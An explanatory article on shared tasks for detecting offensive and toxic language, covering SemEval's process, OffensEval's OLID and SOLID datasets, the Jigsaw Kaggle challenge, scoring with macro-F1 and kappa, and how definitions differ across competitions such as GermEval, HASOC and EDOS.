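# Shared tasks on offensive and toxic language: from labelling posts to marking toxic words

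## What is a shared task, and how does it score a toxicity detector?

A shared task is a research competition in which many teams work on the same problem with the same data. The organisers collect examples, label them and publish part of the collection. Teams use the published part to build their systems, then run them on further examples whose labels the organisers have kept back. The same program scores every team's answers against the hidden labels, and the organisers rank the teams on a leaderboard.

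Since about 2018, much of the research on detecting abusive language online has been done through shared tasks. Large platforms receive far more posts than human moderators can read, so many use software to filter posts or pick out the ones a moderator should see. Nearly all of this software learns from labelled examples. *OffensEval 2023* (Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) credits shared tasks with driving much of the research, because the competitions leave behind datasets, results and systems that other researchers can use.

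Many of these competitions belong to SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, a yearly series of shared tasks on the meaning of text. It grew out of Senseval, which began in 1998 and tested whether programs could distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. SemEval's parent body is the Special Interest Group on the Lexicon of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Researchers propose tasks, experts review the proposals, and the successful proposers run their own competitions under common rules. SemEval does not produce the data. For 2026 it announced thirteen tasks, from humor generation to the detection of machine-written code. Anyone can enter, alone or in a team, and entry is free, according to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

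### From the call to the results

A SemEval task takes more than a year from proposal to workshop. For the 2027 round, SemEval set a proposal deadline of 13 April 2026, asked for training data by 1 September, and scheduled the evaluation for 10 to 31 January 2027. Teams write their papers in February, and the workshop follows in the summer. Proposal reviewers consider, among other things, whether annotators are likely to agree and whether the task leaves room to improve on a simple system. The organisers must supply a scoring program and a baseline, which is a simple system for entrants to start from and try to beat. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. SemEval now suggests adding a stronger one built on a language model.

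The data normally come in three parts. Teams fit their systems to the training data, use the development data to compare versions and choose settings, and use the test data only at the end. For example, *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) covers online polarization, meaning antagonism between social or political groups, which is closely related to hate speech. It divided about 110,000 texts in 22 languages into 73,681 for training, 3,687 for development and 33,288 for testing. According to the POLAR Shared Task's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the organisers published the development labels when the evaluation began and withheld the test labels until the competition ended.

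Even when the labels are hidden, every score a team gets back on the test set reveals something about them. A team that could submit a thousand slightly different versions and see each result could keep the luckiest one. SemEval's 2019 instructions to organisers therefore recommended two separate phases. In the practice phase, teams could make up to 999 submissions and see a public leaderboard. In the evaluation phase, they could make at most ten, the leaderboard was hidden, and SemEval suggested counting only a team's last valid submission. Some tasks were stricter. HatEval, a 2019 task on hate speech, allowed two submissions, according to CodaLab's *SemEval 2019 Task 5* page. Naseem and colleagues allowed 999 in development and five in evaluation. Their participants made 9,886 development submissions and 548 test submissions, so almost all the trial and error took place away from the test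 data.

A short submission window also leaves teams little time to study the test set by hand. OffensEval, the 2019 SemEval task on offensive tweets, released the test tweets for its main sub-task on 15 January 2019 and closed submissions on 17 January. Once the official results are in, however, SemEval advises organisers to reopen the test set with a public leaderboard and a high submission limit, and CodaLab's *OffensEval (SemEval Task)* page lists no closing date for that phase. A researcher who reports a score on the same tweets years later may have made any number of attempts.

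Teams usually upload their systems' answers without code, so the organisers cannot tell from a submission how a system works. A team describes its method in a separate system paper. SemEval asks for enough detail that a reader could mostly reimplement the algorithms. It encourages every team to write a paper, including teams that scored badly, but generally does not require one. The polarization task, however, ranked only teams that submitted a paper.

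### Why a young field took to the format

In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) date the first substantial study of abusive language detection to 2012. They found 63 publicly available training datasets, all from 2016 or later. Platforms hold huge numbers of posts that moderators have already judged, but they seldom share them because of concerns about privacy, ethics and public relations. Researchers mostly collected posts from Twitter, YouTube, Yahoo and elsewhere and labelled them themselves, and many of those collections never became public.

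This made results hard to compare. If one paper reported a score of 0.75 and another 0.85, the second might have had a better method, easier posts, or a broader definition of abuse. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) still found no consistently labelled standard dataset for toxic comments, and noted that datasets in neighbouring areas used such different definitions that they often posed different problems. Labelling also took a lot of work, because abusive posts are rare in a random sample and annotators have to read many harmless ones to find a useful number. In a shared task, many teams use the same labelled data, so each team doesn't have to label its own, and their methods are tested on the same posts under the same definition.

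### The Kaggle competition of 2018

The largest early test of the format came from outside SemEval. In December 2017 Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, published a collection of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and opened the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Systems had to give each comment a probability for each of six labels. van Aken and colleagues count 223,549 comments in the collection, with the labels spread very unevenly:

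| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| Insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% |
| None of the six | 201,081 | 89.9% |

(A comment can have several labels, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

More than 4,500 teams took part. *Kaggle* (2018), a blog post by a member of one of the leading teams, reports that part of the test data was already public, so Jigsaw had to collect and label a new test set and extend the competition by a month. The new comments differed slightly from the training comments. Jigsaw also changed the scoring measure from log loss to ROC AUC. Log loss depends on the exact probabilities a system gives, and teams were gaining points by rescaling their outputs without detecting toxicity any better. ROC AUC depends only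 on the order in which a system ranks the comments.

Kaggle also handles feedback differently from SemEval. During a competition, its public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test set. The private leaderboard uses the rest and decides the final ranking. The blogger's team scored 0.9872 on the private leaderboard and missed a gold medal by 0.0002. The winners scored 0.9885, and one of the blogger's simplest models, a linear classifier using word counts, scored 0.9821. Most of the team's other models did slightly worse on the private leaderboard than on the public one, a sign that they were mildly tuned to the public part of the test set.

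### What counts as an error

Competitions use three overlapping terms for what they want systems to find.

- **Offensive language**, in the OffensEval sense, is any insult, threat or profanity, whether or not it has a target. Swearing about a bad day qualifies.
- **Toxic language**, in Jigsaw's wording, is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.
- **Hate speech** disparages a person or group on the basis of a characteristic such as ethnicity, gender or religion.

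Whichever term a task uses, annotators decide which posts fit it, and the scorer treats their decision, called the gold label, as correct. Each of the detector's answers then falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a post that the annotators called offensive and the detector flags. A false positive (FP) is a harmless post that it flags, a false negative (FN) is an offensive post that it passes, and a true negative is a harmless post that it passes.

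van Aken and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error from the Wikipedia comments. Their system passed "she looks like a horse", an insult without a single rude word. It flagged "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud", in which the writer is apologising. Of the false negatives they sampled, 50% contained no common swear word or hate word, while 60% of the false positives contained swear words.

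### From counts to macro-F1

Three measures summarise these counts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive posts that the detector flags:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A detector can easily get one of them right at the expense of the other. If it flags everything, its recall is perfect and its precision is poor. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low unless both are reasonably high:

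F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The test set for OffensEval's main sub-task shows why organisers need more than accuracy to score a detector. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, report 860 test tweets, of which 240 are offensive and 620 are not. A detector that always answers "not offensive" would be right on 620 of them, an accuracy of 72%, without finding any offensive tweets.

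Macro-F1 exposes the failure by computing F1 once for each class and taking the plain average.

1. For the offensive class, the system has no true positives, no false positives and 240 false negatives. F1 is 0 / (0 + 0 + 240) = 0.
2. For the not-offensive class, the roles switch, and a "positive" is now an answer of "not offensive". The system has 620 true positives, 240 false positives and no false negatives. Precision is 620 / 860 = 0.721 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1,240 / 1,480 = 0.838.
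3. Macro-F1 is (0 + 0.838) / 2 = 0.419, or about 0.42.

Zampieri and colleagues list this baseline at 0.420. A system that gives the same answer to every post cannot reach 0.5 on a two-class task, because one of its two F1 scores is always zero. For comparison, a hypothetical detector flags 220 of the tweets, of which 170 are offensive and 50 are harmless, and misses another 70 offensive tweets.

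| System | Accuracy | F1, offensive | F1, not offensive | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not offensive" | 72% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Always "offensive" | 28% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Imagined detector | 86% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The imagined detector's accuracy is only 14 points higher than that of a system that does nothing, but its macro-F1 is nearly twice as high. The organisers said they chose macro-F1 because the classes were strongly imbalanced. It gives the 240 offensive tweets as a group the same weight as the 620 others.

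The measure does not show whether a system misses too much or flags too much, and the difference may matter a good deal to a moderator. Precision and recall are therefore worth reading alongside it when a task paper reports them. The measure also cannot weight a missed threat more heavily than a missed swear word.

A system can look much better on one measure than on another. Van Aken and colleagues trained a range of classifiers on the Kaggle data and combined them into one system. Its AUC was 0.983, which looks close to perfect, but its macro-F1 over the six labels was 0.791. AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a rare label, AUC can be very high even when most of the flags are wrong. Suppose a system finds 90% of the 689 threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other comments. It makes about 620 correct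 flags and 2,230 false ones, so its precision is 22% and its F1 is 0.35.

### Agreement between annotators

All of these scores take the gold labels for granted. For OffensEval, two people labelled each tweet, a third joined in when they disagreed, and the majority decided. To check labels of this kind, organisers measure how far the annotators agree. Raw percentages flatter the result, since two people who both call most posts harmless will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for this:

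kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If each calls 30 out of 100 posts offensive, by chance they would both say "offensive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of posts and both say "not offensive" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement. If they actually give the same label to 80 posts, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. In the 2026 polarization task, Naseem and colleagues report Fleiss's kappas of 0.83 for Khmer, 0.39 for English and 0.13 for Burmese, all under guidelines adapted from one common set.

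Unreliable labels directly affect the scores. When van Aken and colleagues reread 200 of their system's false positives on the Wikipedia comments, they judged 53% to be toxic after all. The system had lost points on those comments even though the researchers agreed with its answers.

### Labels for posts and marks on words

In all the competitions described so far, systems label each post as a whole, so a long comment with one insult can get the same label as a comment that is nothing but insults. In a 2021 SemEval task, systems instead had to mark the words that make a post toxic. The scorer compared stretches of text inside each post, so a system could be partly right about a single comment.

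## How did OffensEval become the standard benchmark for offensive language?

OffensEval ran at SemEval in 2019 and 2020, and researchers still train and test systems on its data. Before it, most work on abusive posts dealt with one kind of abuse at a time, such as hate speech or cyberbullying. In 2017, Zeerak Waseem and colleagues proposed classifying abuse by whether it targets a particular person or a whole group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. The OffensEval organisers took up the first distinction. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset built around it, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID). It contains 14,100 English tweets, 13,240 for training and 860 for testing.

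### Finding and labelling the tweets

Most tweets are harmless, so the organisers searched Twitter for words and phrases that often accompany insults. They wanted about 30% of the collection to be offensive. In a trial, six experts labelled 300 tweets from nine searches, and the organisers then dropped the three searches with the lowest shares of offensive tweets: "medical marijuana" (none), "they are" (5.9%) and tweets addressed to the *New Yorker* (8.3%). They kept "he is", although only 15% of its trial tweets were offensive, because they were also using "she is" and wanted to avoid a gender bias.

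The full OLID collection also used four political search terms, "MAGA", "antifa", "conservatives" and "liberals", since political tweets tend to contain more insults. Half of OLID's tweets come from political searches and half from the others, with every search contributing equally within its half. For most searches, between 21% and 38% of the tweets were offensive, but the figure was 58.9% in a search for tweets that Twitter had flagged as unsafe. By these proportions, that search supplied about an eighth of OLID's tweets and more than a fifth of its offensive ones.

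Paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight labelled the tweets. The organisers hired only experienced workers and included test questions to exclude careless ones. Two workers first labelled each tweet at all three levels of the scheme. They gave the same answers at every level for about 60% of the tweets, and a third person labelled the rest. The only kappa in the paper, 0.83 for offensive versus not offensive, comes from five annotators labelling 21 trial tweets, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the crowd workers' labels.

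### One tweet through the three levels

*SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) quotes a mild example from OLID: "Anyone care what that dirtbag says?" An annotator answers up to three questions about it.

1. At level A, is the tweet offensive? It contains an insult, so the label is "offensive".
2. At level B, does the offence have a target? "Dirtbag" refers to someone, so the tweet is a "targeted insult". Swearing at nobody in particular would be "untargeted", and the labelling would end there.
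3. At level C, who or what is the target? It is one person, so the label is "individual".

Two other tweets show the remaining options at level C. "Poor sad liberals. No hope for them." targets a group. A tweet telling the NFL, the American football league, that it sucks goes under "other", along with insults to events and issues.

The organisers reasoned that insults to a group are often hate speech and insults to an individual are often cyberbullying, so one set of labels could serve people who study either. The number of examples shrinks quickly from level to level, however:

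| Level A | Level B | Level C | Training | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | – | – | 8,840 | 620 | 9,460 |
| Offensive | Untargeted | – | 524 | 27 | 551 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Individual | 2,407 | 100 | 2,507 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Group | 1,074 | 78 | 1,152 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Other | 395 | 35 | 430 |
| All tweets | | | 13,240 | 860 | 14,100 |

### The 2019 competition

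Nearly 800 teams signed up for OffensEval 2019 and 115 submitted results. Each level was a separate sub-task with its own leaderboard. Teams received only tweets that annotators had labelled offensive for sub-task B, and only those with a target for sub-task C. This kept the three scores independent but made the later sub-tasks easier than in practice, where a tweet that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

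The organisers ran several baselines of their own. One was a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, which here used only the individual words in a tweet. Another was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which can also pick up short patterns of neighbouring words. The task report by Zampieri and colleagues gives these macro-F1 scores:

| System | A: offensive? | B: targeted? | C: which target? |
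|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.660 |
| Tenth place | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.586 |
| Organisers' CNN | 0.800 | 0.690 | 0.470 |
| Organisers' SVM | 0.690 | 0.640 | 0.450 |
| Always the most common label | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.210 |

On sub-task A, 95 of the 104 entries scored below the organisers' CNN. Most of the teams that did better used BERT, a language model Google had released a few months earlier. BERT's developers had trained it on a large amount of ordinary text, mainly by hiding some words and having the model predict them. A team could then fine-tune it on OLID, and fine-tuning needs far fewer labelled examples than training a network from scratch. According to the 2023 survey by Zampieri and colleagues, only 8% of teams used BERT on sub-task A, but they included seven of the top ten.

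The winning team, NULI, tried linear models and an older type of network before choosing the smaller standard version of BERT. It left nearly all the settings at their defaults and went through the training data twice. It also split hashtags into words and replaced emojis with text. NULI scored 1.4 points higher than the runner-up, while places two to six were within one point of each other. The best entry without BERT, a combination of several older networks, scored about 0.81.

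Sub-task B had a surprising winner. The team jhan014, which had come 76th on sub-task A, took first place with what the task report describes as a rule-based keyword filter that looked for strings such as hashtags and signs. In their own paper, Han, Wu and Liu (2019), in *jhan014 at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, describe two methods, a neural network and a formula for scoring how offensive a sentence is and whom it targets. Han and colleagues found that the two were about equally accurate. BERT won again on sub-task C, this time in an entry by the team vradivchev_anikolov, who had also tried many other networks and found that these fitted the training data too closely. (The 2023 survey swaps the winners of sub-tasks B and C.)

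### Why scores fall at the finer levels

The simplest reason is that the training data shrinks from 13,240 tweets for sub-task A to 4,400 for sub-task B and 3,876 for sub-task C. Only 395 of the sub-task C tweets have a target in the "other" class, and these targets are varied. An insult to a football league has little in common with a complaint about an election, so a system has few regularities to learn from.

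Macro-F1 gives rare classes a large weight. On sub-task B, the precision and recall figures for the organisers' SVM imply that it recognised 210 of the 213 targeted tweets but only 6 of the 27 untargeted ones. Its accuracy was 90%, but its macro-F1 was 0.64, the average of its F1 scores of 0.95 on targeted tweets and 0.33 on untargeted ones. If it had found six more untargeted tweets without making any new mistakes, its macro-F1 would have been about 0.765, enough to win the sub-task.

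On sub-task C, the CNN scored 0.75 on individuals, 0.67 on groups and zero on "other". A system that never predicts "other" can reach a macro-F1 of at most 0.617, even if it labels every individual and group correctly. It does best by labelling all 35 "other" tweets as individuals, which lowers the F1 for that class to 200 / 235 = 0.851 and gives a macro-F1 of (0.851 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.617. Only the top four teams scored higher than that, so their systems must have classified at least some of the "other" targets correctly.

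People also find the finer distinctions harder. When five annotators labelled 48 tweets for the next edition of the task, Rosenthal and colleagues measured agreement of 0.988 on whether a tweet was offensive, 0.818 on whether it had a target and 0.630 on what the target was. Their formula gives raw agreement, although the 2020 task report calls the same figures Fleiss's kappa. One cause of the disagreement is that the scheme allows only one answer for the target, but a tweet can insult both a politician and the politician's supporters.

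### Nine million tweets with machine labels

For the 2020 edition, the organisers wanted more data at the finer levels and tweets not found by searching for likely insults. OLID's search terms had favoured openly offensive tweets, which are easier to classify. Rosenthal and colleagues estimated that less than 3% of randomly chosen tweets are offensive, so labelling a random sample by hand would have been slow. The organisers instead collected over 12 million tweets and used software to label about nine million of them. The result was SOLID, the Semi-Supervised Offensive Language Identification Dataset.

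To get a broad sample, they searched for the twenty most common English function words, such as "the" and "of", and used the commoner ones more often. They left out tweets with web links, very short tweets and tweets in other languages. They then labelled the rest by democratic co-training, a method that Zhou and Goldman had proposed in 2004. Several models of different kinds learn from a small set of hand-labelled examples and then label a much larger set together, in the hope that their individual biases will partly cancel out. SOLID used four models:

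- PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is a word-counting method. It measures how strongly a word or a pair of words goes with a class.
- FastText is a small neural network that also uses parts of words, which helps with the odd spellings on Twitter.
- An LSTM is a larger network that processes a tweet in order and can connect words that are far apart.
- BERT brings what it has learned from other text.

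The formula for PMI, where *w* is a word and *c* is a class, is:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

A word that occurs in 1% of all tweets and 3% of offensive ones is three times as common in offensive tweets as in tweets overall, so its PMI with the offensive class is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. A word that is equally common in both has a PMI of zero.

The organisers trained all four models on OLID and ran them on the new tweets. Each model gave every tweet a confidence between 0 and 1 that it was offensive. For "His kissing days are over, he's a pelican now!", BERT gave 0.659, FastText 0.568, PMI 0.523 and the LSTM 0.304. The average is 0.514 and the standard deviation, which measures how far the models differ, is 0.131. A cut-off at 0.5 would label this tweet offensive, but a person who read it decided it was not.

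For each tweet, teams received the average and standard deviation of the four models' scores, but not the separate scores or a final label. They could choose their own cut-offs and discard doubtful cases such as the pelican. Withholding the separate scores kept teams from copying the tendencies of one model. To reduce errors at the finer levels, the organisers passed a tweet on to level B only if all four models classified it as offensive. This left 188,974 tweets, of which about 149,550 went on to level C.

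The organisers counted 1.45 million of the nine million tweets as offensive, or 16%. That is more than five times the rate Rosenthal and colleagues give for random tweets. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, but it suggests that the machine labels contain many false alarms.

### Did the machine labels help?

Gregor Wiedemann's team at the University of Hamburg saw no reason why they should. Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), in *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, argued that labels from models trained on OLID could not contain more useful information than OLID itself. Rosenthal and colleagues tested the question by training two models with and without SOLID and scoring them on the 2019 test tweets:

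| Level | BERT, OLID only | BERT, with SOLID | FastText, OLID only | FastText, with SOLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.662 | 0.720 |
| B | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
| C | 0.589 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.515 |

At level A, where OLID already had thousands of examples, SOLID did not improve BERT's results. It helped the weaker FastText, which could learn from the stronger models' predictions. BERT gained four to five points at the finer levels. Part of that gain may be due to the settings, since BERT had reached 0.705 at level B from OLID alone with different settings, and the level B test set has only 27 untargeted tweets. Wiedemann's objection therefore seems right for a strong model at level A but too sweeping for the levels where hand-labelled data are scarce. For levels A and B, the researchers used only 20,000 SOLID tweets with BERT because adding more brought no improvement.

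### Easy and hard tweets

SOLID also came with new test tweets. To choose them, Rosenthal and colleagues sorted tweets into groups by how confident the four models were, and people then checked most of the groups.

| The models' verdict | Tweets | Offensive, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, confident | 2,380 | 2,187 (92%) |
| Offensive, less sure | 835 | 670 (80%) |
| Not offensive, less sure | 278 | 145 (52%) |
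| Not offensive, confident | 2,500 | not checked |

Over half of the tweets that the models classified as harmless by a narrow margin were offensive. One was "Somebody come get her she's dancing like a stripper", which is insulting but contains no swear word.

BERT scored 0.983 on the easy tweets, about which the models had been confident, and 0.570 on the hard ones. Its score on the easy tweets was high partly because BERT was one of the models used to pick them out. Rosenthal and colleagues also tested a baseline that flagged every tweet containing any of 22 swear words. It scored 0.936 on the easy tweets and 0.580 on the hard ones, where it did slightly better than BERT. They concluded that BERT and FastText were probably relying too much on swear words.

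The organisers built the official English test set for 2020 in the same way. The models labelled 2,500 of its 3,897 tweets as harmless, and nobody checked those labels by hand.

### The 2020 competition

In the second edition, 528 teams signed up, 145 submitted results and 70 wrote papers, a record for a SemEval task. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scores for English sub-task A were extremely close, with the winner at 0.9204, the tenth team at 0.9135 and the 59th at 0.9006. These scores can't be compared with the previous year's best of 0.829 because the two test sets differ too much. Rosenthal and colleagues' BERT, trained on OLID alone, scored 0.816 on the 2019 tweets and 0.922 on SOLID's. The rise in the best score is therefore not good evidence for the organisers' view that SOLID had helped to improve it.

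By this time nearly every team used BERT or one of its successors. Fifty-eight of the 87 teams in the English track used SOLID. Wiedemann's team, UHH-LT, won using SOLID's tweets but not its labels. They took RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more data, and continued its training on 436,123 SOLID tweets by hiding words and having the model predict them. This adapted the model to the language of Twitter before it was trained on any labels. They then fine-tuned it ten times on OLID, each time with a different tenth held out, and combined the ten models' predictions by vote.

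The organisers' report describes this entry as an ensemble, or combination, of ALBERT models, which are more compact relatives of BERT. But Wiedemann and colleagues say they tried that combination only after the deadline, when it scored 0.9225. The extra training on tweets raised the average score of a single RoBERTa model only slightly, from 0.9193 to 0.9212 across ten runs.

Such a model mostly erred by flagging too much. It found 98% of the offensive tweets, but 18% of its flags were wrong. The team thought some of the apparent false alarms reflected inconsistent gold labels. For instance, annotators had marked a tweet as not offensive even though it called two politicians "the biggest joke except maybe for the idiots who elected them".

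Sub-tasks B and C were again harder, although the test sets were larger. The team Galileo won both, scoring 0.746 on B and 0.715 on C. It used the predictions of large models to train other models.

The main change in 2020 was the addition of Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish. Each had hand-labelled data for sub-task A, but no sub-task B or C.

| Language | Training posts | Test posts | Offensive in test | Best macro-F1 | Winning system |
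|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,089,140 | 3,897 | 1,090 | 0.920 | Ten RoBERTa models voting |
| Arabic | 8,000 | 2,000 | 402 | 0.902 | BERT, with emojis turned into words |
| Greek | 8,743 | 1,544 | 425 | 0.852 | Multilingual BERT with added vocabulary |
| Turkish | 31,756 | 3,528 | 716 | 0.826 | XLM-RoBERTa trained on all five languages |
| Danish | 2,961 | 329 | 41 | 0.812 | A BERT for Danish |

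The teams built their datasets in very different ways, so these scores don't show that Danish insults are harder to detect than Arabic ones. The Arabic team collected only tweets with at least two uses of "ya", a particle for addressing someone, because people often use it in insults. One native speaker labelled them. The Greek team searched for abusive words and for hashtags about television and politics, and three volunteers judged each tweet. The Turkish team avoided searching for offensive content, and a single volunteer labelled most of the tweets. The Danish comments came from Facebook, Reddit and a tabloid newspaper. The Danish test set had 41 offensive comments, so each one a system missed lowered its recall by 2.4 points.

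Using the same labels in five languages made one new experiment possible. The team Galileo fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in about a hundred languages, on all five datasets together. The team won the Turkish track, ahead of two Turkish teams with tools made for their language, and was the only one to reach the top three in every language. Older methods could still compete where data were scarce. In Danish, a team that used no neural network came sixth out of 38.

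### Reuse since 2020

In their 2023 survey, Zampieri and colleagues call the OLID scheme the "de facto standard" for general research on offensive language. They are describing their own work, but others have adopted it. HASOC, a yearly competition on hate speech and offensive content, used all three levels for a 2022 task in Marathi, an Indian language. Researchers have also mapped OLID's top level onto the labels of other datasets so that a system can learn from several of them. Another group retrained BERT on about 1.4 million offensive tweets from SOLID to produce fBERT, a model for offensive language. Universities in Britain and the United States have used OLID in their courses, and some students have published the results.

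The survey attributes the competition's popularity to the range of abuse that the scheme covers and the arrival of BERT just before the first edition. The timing probably mattered a good deal, because many researchers wanted to try a new kind of model and OffensEval gave them a public dataset and a long list of scores to beat.

OffensEval's success has since become another reason to use its data. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) chose OLID for its three-level structure and its use at SemEval. In July 2026, *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) still used the official test set of 860 tweets for its final results. It compares handling the three levels in a cascade with handling them jointly. In the training data, the largest class outnumbers the smallest by about 2 to 1 at level A, 7.5 to 1 at level B and 6 to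 1 at level C, so the paper adapts the training method to each level. Later tests of large language models have also used the OffensEval data.

### What the labels leave out

The scheme leaves out the other half of Waseem's proposal, the distinction between explicit and implicit abuse. A veiled insult and an obscene one get the same label, so researchers who want to measure how well a system handles veiled insults have to sort the tweets again. The hard tweets in SOLID suggest that systems fail most often on veiled insults. The labels also don't show how serious an offence is. A death threat and "dirtbag" can both be labelled as targeted insults to an individual, and at level A an angry swear word about the weather gets the same label as both.

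OLID also presents each tweet without the conversation around it. To protect users, the organisers did not store tweet IDs or any information about who wrote the tweets, and they replaced user names and links with placeholders. Nobody can therefore look up the conversation to check whether a reply was an insult or a joke between friends.

OLID's group category matches hate speech less closely than the scheme's purpose suggests. Its definition of a group includes people with the same political affiliation, and half of the dataset's tweets come from political searches. Many definitions of hate speech leave out political affiliation, so they would not cover the tweet "Poor sad liberals", which OLID puts in the same class as an ethnic slur.

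## Do competitions on hate, aggression, sexism and toxicity measure the same thing?

Between 2018 and 2023, organisers other than OffensEval's ran competitions on aggression, profanity, toxicity, misogyny and sexism, each with its own definitions and its own way of finding posts. The categories overlap, but a high score in one competition is weak evidence that a system will do well in another.

| Competition | Language | Source | Labels | Labelled items |
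|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC 2018 | English, Hindi | Facebook | Overtly, covertly or not aggressive | 15,000 per language, plus test sets |
| GermEval 2018 | German | Twitter | Profanity, insult, abuse, other | 8,541 |
| HASOC 2020 | English, German, Hindi | Twitter | Hate, offensive, profane, none | 13,048 |
| DETOXIS 2021 | Spanish | News sites, forums | Toxicity from 0 to 3 | 4,359 |
| GermEval 2021 | German | Facebook | Toxic or not | 4,188 |
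| MAMI 2022 | English | Memes | Misogynous or not, then four types | 11,000 |
| EDOS 2023 | English | Gab, Reddit | Sexist or not, then 4 categories, then 11 | 20,000 |

### One tweet under seven definitions

Suppose someone tweets "The fucking train is late again." The tweet insults nobody, but under OffensEval's rules it is offensive at level A, where profanity is enough, and untargeted at level B.

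GermEval, a series of competitions on German text, also had a top-level class for offensive tweets in 2018. Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018), in *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, put swearing aimed at no one into a separate class below it, "profanity", and noted that people also swear for emphasis in cheerful tweets. HASOC has a similar class. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, define it as unacceptable language without hate or offence. But HASOC's top-level class, "hate and offensive", includes profanity, so anyone who uses only that level groups the tweet about the late train with racial hatred. At GermEval 2021 the tweet would count as toxic because the criteria there include vulgar language.

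The train tweet is probably harmless under three other schemes. *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (Kumar, Reganti and colleagues, 2018), which supplied TRAC's labels, defines verbal aggression as language intended to damage the target's social identity, and the tweet has no such target. The paper also excludes friendly banter, however abusive the words. The tweet is not hateful under HatEval, which covered only hate against immigrants and women, and it is not sexist under EDOS.

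Hostile posts can also be polite. The EDOS organisers give "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as an example of sexism, although it contains no rude word and is phrased as a compliment. Kumar and colleagues give "can an anti-national get bail?" as an example of covert aggression, an attack in the form of a polite question. A filter that looks for swear words would miss both of these but flag the train example.

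Even schemes with similar class names classify some insults differently. GermEval 2018 labels calling one person "scum" as abuse, its most serious class, because the organisers put all dehumanising language there. HASOC's guidelines label dehumanising an individual as "offensive" and keep "hate" for attacks on groups, including people who share a social status or, as in OLID, a political opinion.

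### The same label can hold different posts

The content of a class depends on how the organisers found their posts as well as on its definition. GermEval 2018 and HASOC 2020 both divided offensive tweets into profanity, insults to individuals and attacks on groups, with roughly matching definitions. Their training data came out very differently:

| Share of offensive tweets | GermEval, German | HASOC, German | HASOC, English | HASOC, Hindi |
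|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 4% | 58% | 74% | 17% |
| Insult, or "offensive" | 35% | 21% | 17% | 55% |
| Abuse, or "hate" | 61% | 22% | 9% | 28% |

For GermEval, Wiegand and colleagues collected tweets from about 100 users, starting with people who regularly posted offensive tweets, many of them about migrants and the German government. For HASOC, Mandl and colleagues used a deliberately weak classifier to pick likely candidates from a general archive of tweets, which they say brought in a lot of profanity. A system trained on HASOC's German tweets therefore learns mainly from swearing, while one trained on GermEval's learns mainly from attacks on groups.

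GermEval 2021 used a much broader definition of toxicity, designed for comments on a political talk show's Facebook page. *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task* (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) lists vulgarity, insults and discrimination, but also sarcasm, repeated use of capital letters, attempts to discredit people and accusations of lying. Sarcasm was the most common feature, appearing in 37% of the toxic training comments and 59% of the toxic comments collected for the test set, which came from a later period. The organisers then removed some comments to bring the overall share of toxic comments closer to that in the training data. Systems were therefore tested on a rather different mixture of toxic comments from the one they were trained on, even though the definition stayed the same.

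DETOXIS graded severity, which most of the other schemes do not. Gonzalo, Montes y Gomez and Rosso (2021) report that 31 groups entered its yes-or-no task and 24 entered the task with levels from 0 to 3. According to *AI-UPV at IberLEF-2021 DETOXIS task* (2021), the training data had 808 mildly toxic comments, 269 toxic ones and 69 very toxic ones. About 70% of the comments labelled toxic in the yes-or-no task are therefore only mildly toxic, and a system could do quite well on that task without recognising the worst comments.

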